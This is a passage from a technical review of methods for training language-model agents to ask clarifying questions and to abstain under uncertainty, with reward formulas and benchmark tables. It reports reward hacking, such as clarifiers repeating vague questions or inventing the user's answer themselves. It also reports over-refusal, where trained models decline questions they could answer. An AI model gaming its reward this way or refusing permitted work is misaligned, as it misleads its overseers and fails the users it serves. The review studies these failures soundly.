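The trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one and recovered nearly all the benefit of full information. But that benefit was small, because this agent failed more than four-fifths of the tasks even when it knew exactly what the user wanted.

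The paper's main result is that the clarifier raised the success rate by 3.7 points, averaged over five agents, while adding 0.3 steps per task. However, the figures for the individual agents average to 3.4 points. Those figures also give the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail tasks, and the airline gains were larger. Weighting every task equally gives a gain of about 2.6 points.

In another test, the researchers rewarded the clarifier only for how probable the goal was after the reply, without subtracting how probable it was before. Success with the Qwen3-8B agent fell to 12.8%. This is hard to explain, because the earlier probability is the same for every possible question at a given point, and subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which questions score above average. The drop may come from chance, or from how that version scored a decision to stay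 silent.

### Rubrics and judges

A developer can also specify what a good question must find out. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) turns ordinary question-answering tasks into conversations with a list of checkpoints, such as "which quarters" and "which currency" for the quarterly table. The reward uses this list as a rubric to encourage questions about the missing items. A language-model judge decides whether each message asks for clarification. If it does, the judge plays the user and reveals only what the agent explicitly asked for. The judge also scores the final answer.

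Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, AskBench, has two parts: AskMind, where requests lack information, and AskOverconfidence, where they contain a false premise that the model should correct. They report that training improved accuracy, rubric coverage and efficiency, including in subject areas the training hadn't covered. A rubric gives clear credit for each question, but someone has to produce one for every training request. Li and colleagues object that this doesn't scale.

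*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge but doesn't give it a checklist for each request. The model gets up to 1 point for writing out its reasoning and then a question in the required format. It also gets a score from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, for qualities of the question such as relevance, clarity and specificity. Whether the agent completes the task doesn't affect the reward. The training data are 25,000 synthetic conversations containing ambiguities that only a question can resolve, based on a dataset of people booking hotels, restaurants and trains.

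| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |

The gain over the untrained model is 20.5 points in this table and 20.14 in Acikgoz and colleagues' abstract. This is a large improvement, but the question reward may not have caused it. DPO on pairs of conversations, one with clarifying questions and one without, did almost exactly as well, and the half-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The test also used the same part of the booking dataset as the training conversations, and the same Claude model wrote the training conversations, judged the questions and played the user.

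### Comparing the result with and without the question

A reply can be informative without being useful. CLEAT (Huang et al., October 2026) therefore trains the agent on the measure of a question's value described earlier, which compares the agent's average results with and without the question.

In the quarterly table example, asking carries a penalty of 0.05. The question is therefore worth −0.05 when the user wanted calendar quarters, which the agent would have guessed, and 0.95 when the user wanted fiscal quarters. Since 70% of users want calendar quarters, the average is 0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.25. In the opening GRPO example, dividing by the standard deviation turned the same rewards into an average advantage of −0.8 for asking. CLEAT doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the average stays at 0.25 and training favours asking.

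These comparisons train both the agent and a smaller model, the controller, which predicts the value of each possible question. During training, the controller chooses which questions to try. After training, it asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent continue. Its predictions never serve as rewards, so the agent can't gain reward by exploiting the controller's mistakes.

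Huang and colleagues also reran several rival methods with the same model, Qwen3-4B. These are five of their ten settings, each averaged over three runs:

| Score out of 100 | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Deng and colleagues' reward | InfoPO | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 35.4 | 63.7 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 23.8 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 20.9 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
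| AskMind | 38.7 | 39.7 | 42.9 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| IN3, judging whether a task is vague | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 84.0 |

CLEAT scored highest in all ten settings. The other question rewards helped surprisingly little. InfoPO beat the plain outcome reward in six of the ten settings, and Deng and colleagues' reward beat it in five, which is no better than chance. The comparison may understate these rewards, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully than their own, and Deng and colleagues designed their reward for a separate clarifier. It is still the most direct comparison between these rewards, and it gives no strong reason to expect information gain to beat an outcome reward in general.

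The IN3 score is less impressive than it looks, since an agent that asked every time would score 88.0% on that test.

The researchers also tested choosing which questions to try in training by estimated information gain instead of predicted value. Compared with no guidance, this helped in four of six settings but lowered the airline and telecom scores by 3.3 and 2.0 points. Choosing by predicted value did better in all six. The researchers suggest this may be because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

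Freezing CLEAT's controller after its initial training lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points. CIGAsk's scoring model worked better frozen, but its unfrozen version relied on the current model's own probabilities, while CLEAT's controller learns from new task results. Those results can change for good reasons. For example, an agent that learns to find the fiscal year in the company's files no longer gains much by asking about it.

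CLEAT also has practical limitations. The controller chooses from a fixed list of things to ask about, and another fixed component words the question. The method has to restart a conversation from the same point at least four times, which real users would not tolerate.

The other methods depend on information that may be just as hard to get:

| Method | A question earns more if... | What the developer must supply |
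|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | The reply makes the right answer likelier | The right answer and an ambiguity label |
| InfoPO | The reply changes the agent's next action | A score for the finished task |
| Deng and colleagues | The reply makes the user's goal likelier | A written description of the goal |
| Zhao and colleagues | It covers an item on the rubric | A rubric for every request |
| SpeakRL | A judge rates it highly | A judge and ambiguous conversations |
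| CLEAT | The agent does better after asking it | A score for the task and a restartable conversation |

### Questions that earn a reward without helping

In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, the clarifier soon learned to earn high rewards by repeating vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The ordinary simulated user was so cooperative that it answered by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. Such questions didn't help with tasks where the agent needed a particular detail. The researchers then trained with a stricter simulated user, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all." or asks the clarifier to be more specific.

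Li and colleagues build a similar rule into their simulated user, but found two other failures. Sometimes the model wrote a question and then made up a plausible answer instead of waiting for the user. Sometimes it restated the request as a statement and presented that as its question. Neither gives the user anything to answer, but a program that only checks for the question format would count both as asking. About twice as many of the model's questions failed in these and similar ways when it was trained without the bonus. One of the paper's examples of a sensible question, which begins "Do you mean which US gangster was scheduled to be released from Alcatraz", also sounds more like a restatement than a request for a missing detail.

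InfoPO could in principle reward vague questions too, since a long reply to one may greatly change the agent's next action. Kong and colleagues examined the 10% of turns with the highest information reward. Of these, 58.8% were questions about a specific missing detail and 12.4% were generic open questions. Longer replies led to only slightly higher information rewards. Generic questions became much more common when the researchers gave the information reward a fixed weight, so reducing its weight when the outcome reward is informative seems to help limit them.

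A good question can also lose its reward if the simulated user answers it wrongly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the agent's ask rate fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. In one case, the agent sensibly asked which period the user meant, and the smaller model replied "Fiscal Year 2019" instead of the first to the second quarter. That reply would make the right answer less likely and could turn the question's reward negative. The researchers checked eight of the model's replies by hand, and only one matched the user's intent. A 7-billion-parameter model got all eight right, and training with it worked nearly as well as training with GPT-4o.

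Judges can reward questions that merely sound good. Deng and colleagues trained one version of their clarifier on a language model's ratings of question quality. With the Qwen3-8B agent, this version matched their own method on retail tasks, at 18.3%, but scored only 8.0% on airline tasks, where the agent without a clarifier scored 14.3%. In SpeakRL, the model's written reasoning late in training includes plans to "confirm the user's current travel plans". A judge may rate that as careful, but it resembles the request for confirmation that earned Olivia Lopez's clarifier a negative reward.

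SpeakRL also has no penalty for needless questions, as Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge. Its format reward even encourages the model to ask when a request is already clear, because a reply without a question gets partial credit at best. The conversations in their test still became shorter, so the model evidently didn't ask without limit there.

CIGAsk penalises needless questions, but they can still outnumber useful ones when most requests are clear. Subtracting the same small penalty from every question's information-gain reward wouldn't fix this, because CIGAsk compares each question's reward only with those of other questions, so the penalty would cancel out. The penalty has to go into the score for the whole attempt, where GRPO compares attempts that include questions with attempts that don't.

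## Asking during long work tasks

Researchers tested many rewards for asking questions on short conversations. Li and colleagues, for example, let their model ask up to three questions before answering a question about a table. An agent that works for dozens of steps also has to decide when to ask. It may not notice missing information until it opens a file, and by then it may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

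Suppose the quarterly table is the start of a 40-step report, and later charts and a summary use its figures. The agent guesses calendar quarters, which is wrong for 30% of users, and keeps working. If it asks later and the guess was wrong, it has to redo everything that depends on the table. But it might also find the answer in the company's files and never need to ask. Let w be the cost of redoing the work, r the chance that the agent finds the answer itself, and c the penalty for a question:

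- Cost of asking now: c
- Cost of working on and asking later if necessary: 0.3w + (1 − r) × c

Waiting is better only when 0.3w < r × c. If c is 0.05 and the agent has an even chance of finding the answer (r = 0.5), w has to be below about 0.08. It therefore makes sense for the agent to look through a few files before asking, because there is little to redo, but usually not to draw ten charts.

### How long an answer stays useful

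In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati and colleagues measured how a delayed answer affects agents' work by controlling when the answer arrived. They took 84 tasks with deliberate gaps from LHAW and disabled the agents' tool for asking. Instead, a simulated user sent the missing fact, such as that the result should be a CSV file. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model usually needed with complete instructions. In two other conditions, the agent either had complete instructions from the start or never received the fact. This design separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at noticing a gap.

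The tasks came from three existing benchmarks, which cover tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work (TheAgentCompany) and code repair (SWE-Bench Pro). Four models attempted the tool-use tasks and three attempted the others, for more than 6,000 runs in all. The table counts a task as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. "Input" means missing information about which data to use or where to find it.

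| Tasks and missing information | Complete instructions | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Coding, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Coding, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Coding, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
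| Office, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Office, input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

The effect is clearest in the tool-use tasks with an unclear goal. An answer 10% of the way through the task restored nearly all the lost performance, while an answer at 30% restored about a quarter. These tasks usually took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. This result comes from only 18 cases, each a single model's attempt at one task. The models solved 14 with the answer at 10% and 9 with the answer at 30%.

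Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look, and some of what it learns stays useful when the answer arrives. But if it doesn't know that the user wants a CSV file, it may build everything around another format. In one such task, two of three models had to discard three to five actions when they received the answer halfway through. By 90% of the way through, all the models had already finished in the wrong format.

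Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that answers lose value with time, at a rate that depends on the task and on what is missing. The results don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that an answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer. On the coding tasks, an answer given 90% of the way through still beat no answer for every type of missing information. For an unclear goal, it kept about two-thirds of the benefit of complete instructions. Where a late answer did score below no answer, the difference was never more than about three cases. The coding results may understate how much value answers lose with time, because some of those tasks usually took a single action, so the answer arrived at the same moment in all five conditions.

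The researchers explain the decline with a simple bound:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact. The bound is too strict because it assumes that the agent can't undo its actions. If an agent's first three actions all depend on the type of quarter, C is 1 and, by the bound, the answer is worthless, although the agent could start again. An agent can't undo a cancelled flight, but it can undo most edits to a file, which may be why late answers still helped with code.

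Starting again does waste work, though. Gulati and colleagues counted an action before the answer as wasted if it had no match in runs with complete instructions. On office tasks, the wasted share of these actions rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. In a 40-action task, the higher figure is about 8 of the first 36 actions. On coding tasks, the average rose from 0.7 wasted actions to 10.4. Some of these actions may have given the agent useful information, so the researchers treat the counts as upper limits.

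### When agents ask if left to decide

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 office sessions in which the agents had a tool for asking and chose when to use it:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | n/a | not reported |

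GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or the calendar year. Claude asked broader ones, such as what format the user wanted. Claude still succeeded more often, but so few sessions succeeded that the difference is only weak evidence of whose questions were better.

The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is a strange label because every task was missing details and the agents' prompt included instructions to ask for them. This also makes Gemini's failure to ask more remarkable.

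They also report that no model asked within the best period for any type of information. Yet they also found that questions about inputs are useful until about halfway through a task, which is roughly when GPT-5.2 and Claude first asked. Their estimate of the best period for goal questions comes mainly from the tool-use tasks. On the office tasks, where they observed when agents chose to ask, an earlier answer about the goal made no clear difference. These models plausibly asked about goals too late, but the study doesn't show that asking earlier would have helped in these sessions.

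### Training an agent to ask midway

A long task makes the credit assignment problem worse, because the final result depends on so many actions besides the questions. Trinh and colleagues avoided this in HIL-BENCH by rewarding questions directly. Their agent, Qwen3 32B, earned:

- 0.3 for each question that hit a planted gap
- −0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated
- the share of the task's gaps it had found, at the end

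Agents got no reward for solving the task. On a task with five gaps, an agent that finds four of them with five questions gets a reward of 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. An agent that needs fifty questions to find the same four gets −2.6, which is worse than the 0 it would get for never asking.

The reward still encourages fairly speculative questions. With four gaps, each hit adds 0.3 plus 0.25 from the final share, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. Only about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on coding tasks were relevant, but its expected reward would still rise if it asked more questions of the same quality.

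For *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 held-out tasks of both kinds. Precision and recall both improved. In a blog post for Scale AI, they report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks. Pass rates also rose, even though they weren't part of the reward. That makes sense in this benchmark, because an agent can hardly pass a task without resolving all the gaps in it.

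Each copy also improved on the kind of task it had not trained on, though by less. Trinh and colleagues call this the strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill, namely to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone and to act on it. The transfer is encouraging, but at least two simpler habits could produce it:

- Every task in training and testing had three to five gaps, so a model that learned to ask several questions per task would find more gaps in both domains.
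- The same Llama model judged the questions in both domains, and it rejected broad ones. A model that learned to ask about one narrow detail at a time would raise its precision everywhere.

Both habits are useful, but neither requires the model to detect when something is missing. The agents were also told that a knowledgeable person was available and to ask when they couldn't resolve something, according to Scale's description of the benchmark. An agent without that instruction might behave differently.

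The samples are also small. The thirty tasks contain about 110 gaps, enough that the 28-point gain is unlikely to be chance. The pass rate is much less certain, with a margin of error of around 15 points either way. The researchers don't quantify the transfer gains in their text, so it is hard to say whether they exceed the noise.

The missing test is to give the trained model complete tasks and count its questions. HIL-BENCH already has a version of every task with all the answers filled in. If the model still asked three or four questions on these versions, it would have learned to ask out of habit rather than to judge when a question is needed. Adding complete tasks could also improve the training. Every question on them would lower the reward by 0.1 and earn nothing, so the existing reward would teach the model not to ask when nothing is missing.

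The reward also doesn't depend on when the agent asks. A question gets 0.3 whether the agent asks it before writing a query or after building the whole report. Reducing the reward for later questions would unfairly penalize an agent that couldn't have noticed the missing information earlier. A better penalty would grow with the number of steps since the agent could first have noticed it, but someone would have to record when that was.

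This behaviour may also change a lot between model versions. GPT-5.5, the newest model on the benchmark's leaderboard, resolved 55% of the gaps in coding tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.4. Trinh and colleagues don't say what caused the improvement.

### Which missing facts matter most

HIL-BENCH treats all gaps as equally important, but in ordinary work some gaps matter more than others, and users cannot answer some questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured both before designing a reward. They used the results to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions about bug reports and passes the answers to a separate coding agent.

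They began with experts' notes on 112 badly underspecified reports and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 reports three times each, removing different categories each time. The coding agent solved 23.7% of the 700 shortened reports it attempted, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete versions.

To see which categories mattered, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the categories present in a report, then used Shapley values to measure each category's contribution. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when one category is added to each possible combination of the others. Suppose predicted success is 20% with neither the error message nor the software version, 35% with only the error message, 25% with only the version, and 45% with both. The error message adds 15 points alone and 20 when the version is already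 there, so its Shapley value is 17.5 points. The version's value, calculated the same way, is 7.5 points.

The table gives the resulting weights, scaled to add up to 1, and the share of each model's questions in each category:

| Category | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
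| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the order of the weights an indicative trend, because the margins of error overlap. They also argue that the facts people most often leave out aren't the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict. In their text, 65% of the reports lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, while their table reverses these percentages. If the table is correct, the information missing most often is also the most important.

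### Which questions users can answer

The researchers also had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened reports, and looked for features that were more common in the questions that the complete report could answer. Four patterns stood out:

| Pattern | Easier to answer | Harder to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can see | The error trace | The order in which internal components run |
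| Ask for a precise value | Which Python version the user has | Which version would be best |
| Keep the request small | A ten-line script that shows the bug | A description of the whole system |
| Ask for something the user can do | Run a test and share the output | Predict the effect of rewriting the code |

These patterns would also help outside software. A user can more easily name the month the company's fiscal year starts, or paste last quarter's table, than describe how the finance department structures its data.

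Asking more questions didn't steadily raise the agent's success rate. The share of answerable questions fell as the number grew, and success levelled off.

### CLARITI's reward and results

CLARITI's reward checks a whole set of questions in four stages:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report.
2. Diversity is the share that aren't near-copies of each other or of questions about other reports.
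3. Answerability is the share that the complete report answers.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the questions' categories.

A set that fails any stage earns no reward. Otherwise, the reward is the average of the four scores. The order of the stages prevents some easy ways of gaming the reward. For example, checking for redundant questions first stops the model from getting a perfect answerability score by asking for a failed build's exit code when the report already gives it.

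Using the agent's success as the reward would have been more direct, but every set of questions in training would then have needed a full run of the coding agent. The four scores need only a language-model judge. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples and then applied GRPO to 1,000 other reports. They tested it on 250 reports from different software projects, with GPT-5 as the simulated user:

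| Source of questions | Issues solved | Average questions | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI after fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
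| Complete report | 41.6% | 0 | n/a |

CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The two differed by only three issues solved, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. CLARITI made up three-quarters of the drop in success caused by the missing information.

Answerability explains less of this than the researchers suggest. CLARITI's questions were barely more answerable than GPT-5's. The version trained with fine-tuning alone had a higher share of answerable questions but did little better than asking nothing. Dropping the answerability stage cut success by 12 points, although the share of answerable questions fell by only 3. GPT-5 nano had an equally low share but solved more issues. Something else probably changed in that training run, such as which questions the model asked.

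Most of even the final model's questions went unanswered. It asked three questions per report, and 37% of them were answerable, so a user could answer about one. Real users might be able to answer more or fewer, but the module is still far from asking only questions that people can answer.

The form of the reward may also help explain why CLARITI asks so little. All four scores are averages over the questions asked, so another question raises the reward only if it scores above the current average. This favours a short list of good questions. HIL-BENCH's reward adds up over questions and gives credit for every gap found, which favours finding them all. The better design depends on whether the agent can succeed with some gaps still open.

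### Information gathering for writing tasks

Software has tests that show whether an answer helped, but a lesson plan or a legal memo doesn't. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained a model to ask questions about writing tasks from 25 professional fields. The model receives the aim of the task and the facts a user would normally provide, but not the expert's procedure or the required format. It can ask a simulated user up to five questions, and then GPT-4o writes the text.

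A question earns 1 if answering it requires at least one sentence of the hidden material, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on this reward with PPO and scored the final texts by the share of a checklist that they satisfied:

| Model asking the questions | Checklist score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.51 |
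| GPT-4o, supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.65 |

Imitating synthetic conversations made both models slightly worse, while the question reward produced a large gain. The gain over the untrained model was largest in the humanities (0.45 to 0.71) and smallest in technology (0.48 to 0.53).

Three annotators also compared the trained model's outputs with those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, in 30 pairs. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. The "42%" in the abstract is the difference between these figures. The annotators were told to favour questions that inspire new ideas over questions that clarify details, so the results measure how useful the questions are for brainstorming more than for filling in missing information.

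Some of the trained model's questions would puzzle a real user. For a maths lesson plan, it asked the user how to create "a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the pupils during class, which a teacher would probably want the assistant to work out. The simulated user can answer because it has access to the expert's procedure. Such a broad question also has a good chance of relating to at least one hidden sentence, which is all the reward requires, and useless questions carry no penalty.

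### A separate questioner or a trained agent

CLARITI and the writing model use one model for the questions and another for the work. A developer can therefore train a small model cheaply and attach it to a large one, including a commercial model that the developer can't retrain. Training a separate model also can't damage the agent's other skills. When Sun and colleagues trained the agent itself with PPP, its success at repairing code from complete requests fell slightly.

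But a separate questioner may ask about things the agent could find out or guess correctly on its own. CLARITI's weights come from one coding agent, Seed-OSS-36B. A stronger agent might reproduce a bug and read the error message itself, and the type of question CLARITI favours would then waste the user's time. CLARITI also struggles to identify missing information when this requires understanding the code in depth, and the researchers found GPT-5 better at this.

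CLARITI's greatest limitation for long tasks is that it asks all its questions before the work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the gaps in HIL-BENCH's database tasks when it couldn't explore the database. A questioner that reads only the request would probably miss them too, however well it was trained.

Deng and colleagues' clarifier, a separate model, can ask after any tool call. It has the same information as the agent, but the developer has to run a second model throughout the task, and the agent still has to make good use of the answers. In STaR-GATE, learning to use the answers accounted for most of the improvement.

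These results come from different tasks and agents, so they can't show which design is better. Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared the two designs on one task, a shopping game, and their small add-on slightly outscored training the whole model with reinforcement learning. However, the agent in that game had no files to explore.

For long tasks, a developer could reasonably combine the two approaches. A small questioner model could check the goal before the agent starts, when an answer is most useful and no work has to be redone. The agent could then learn to ask about missing information that it discovers only while working. That training would need long tasks, some with missing information and some without, and the shortage of such tasks may be a bigger obstacle than the choice between one model and two.

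## Teaching a model to say it does not know

A clarifying question does not help when the user is unavailable, does not know the answer, or wanted the agent to find the missing fact. The agent then has to guess or abstain. An ordinary outcome reward gives it no reason to abstain, because a wrong answer scores no worse than saying it does not know.

### Examples that end in "I don't know"

R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, teaches abstention by supervised fine-tuning. The developer has the model answer questions with known answers, then builds a training set that keeps the model's correct answers and replaces its wrong ones with "I don't know". Fine-tuning on this set is meant to teach the model to answer the questions it can get right and decline the rest.

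A model trained to say "I don't know" may learn to decline often, whether or not it knows the answer. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used R-Tuning to train Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank factual questions. The model abstained fairly accurately on new questions of the same kind, but the share of science exam questions it answered correctly fell from 65.3% to 14.6%. The paper's other scores imply that it declined roughly 70% of the science questions it had answered correctly before. About half its training examples would have ended in "I don't know", which may explain why it declined so often.

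The labels also become outdated when later training changes what the model can do. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, on difficult mathematics problems. It solved about 50% of them before reinforcement learning and 66% afterwards. R-Tuning labels made at the start would have taught it to decline about half the problems, and by the end it could have solved around a third of those.

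When Jha and colleagues did start from such labels, the model solved only 21% of the problems after reinforcement learning and was right 39% of the time when it answered. Replacing 30% of the answers with "I don't know" at random gave better results, 35% and 57%, even though those labels had nothing to do with what the model knew. The researchers think the R-Tuning version did worse because it refused too often. It declined about 60% of the time after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct the problem. Their test sets had only around 100 questions, so small differences in these figures mean little.

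### A price for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels that say what the model knows. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose Reinforced Hesitation, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The developer chooses λ to reflect how much harm a mistake does. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

- Abstaining earns 0
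- Answering earns p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ on average
- Answering is better when p(1 + λ) > λ, that is, when p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 3, the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. An agent that can't reach the user should therefore decline to build the quarterly table, because its guess that the user means calendar quarters is right only 70% of the time. If it can reach the user, asking a question is still the best choice, because it earns 0.95.

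The formula also gives the penalty at which a model should switch from answering to abstaining, λ = p / (1 − p). In the table, p is 0.7, so the switch comes at a penalty of about 2.3. An ordinary outcome reward has λ = 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues (2025), sets λ to 1, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

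Stating the penalty in a prompt has little effect without training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer would cost up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Training worked much better. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems (some of the values follow from others in the paper):

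| Penalty in training | Chance of being right needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The model trained with λ = 10 lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer really deserves a penalty of 10, because the model would then score 0.35 per problem, compared with 0.25 for the λ = 1 model and −0.25 for the model that always answered. If a wrong answer deserves a penalty of only 1, the λ = 1 model scores highest.

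When one model abstains, a system can also pass the problem to another. Mohamadi and colleagues gave logic puzzles to their most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one after each abstention. This solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 attempts. Repeatedly asking the same λ = 1 model raised its score from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could solve many of the puzzles it had declined. A trained "I don't know" may therefore reflect how one attempt went more than what the model can do.

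With the largest penalty tested, training failed to find a much better policy that the model could have learned. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on the same puzzles with a penalty of λ = 20 for each wrong answer, it learned to decline every puzzle, which earns 0. The copy trained with λ = 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under the same penalty of 20.

### Why one penalty can move every question

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether the switch happens where the formula predicts. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered school mathematics problems. The predicted switch is therefore at λ = 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties on both sides of it, then tested it on 500 new problems:

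| Penalty | Multiple of the predicted switch | Chance needed to answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.36 | 4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The original model abstained on 2% of the problems, so penalties below the switch changed almost nothing. The derivation applies to one question at a time, and the model solved some problems on every attempt and others rarely. It should therefore have declined the hard problems at moderate penalties and kept answering the easy ones at high penalties. Instead, when λ was below 2.34, it answered most of the problems it was likely to get wrong. When λ was 9.36, it declined even the problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

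The explanation lies in how an update on one problem affects the others. Bottman and Oblomkov use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With n attempts at a problem and a probability h that the model answers it, the average push towards answering is:

push = (n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for answering − average reward for abstaining)

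A training update on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on other problems, by an amount that depends on how similar the updates for the two problems are. "I don't know" is the same reply to every problem, so an update that makes it more likely on one problem probably makes it more likely on others.

Imagine 100 problems, of which the model always solves 50 and solves the other 50 in 40% of attempts, for an average of 70%. If h is the same for all of them and every update affects every problem equally, only the sum of the pushes matters. These are the sums, leaving out the common factor:

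- λ = 1.87: 50 × 1 + 50 × (0.4 − 0.6 × 1.87) = about +14, so the model answers everything, including the hard problems
- λ = 9.36: 50 × 1 + 50 × (0.4 − 0.6 × 9.36) = about −211, so it declines everything, including the easy problems

The sum changes sign at the penalty that suits the model's average accuracy. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how strongly updates spread in their logic and bug-finding experiments, but not for abstention. In the logic task, an update on one kind of problem moved the model's verdict on the opposite kind about as much as on the same kind.

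At 1.25 times the switch, the model did better than predicted and kept answering 94% of the problems. Its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, so answering became the better choice before the model stopped answering. The race in the title is between this rise in accuracy and the decline in answering. At four times the switch, accuracy rose only to 77–80%, below the required 90%, and the model had stopped answering by step 80. GRPO then had no answers to reinforce, just as it can't reinforce questions that a model never asks.

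The results of Jha and colleagues fit the same account. They fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, on multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, Granite 2B was right 48% of the time when it answered, and Qwen3 4B 71%:

| Reward for abstaining | Chance needed to answer | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
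| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

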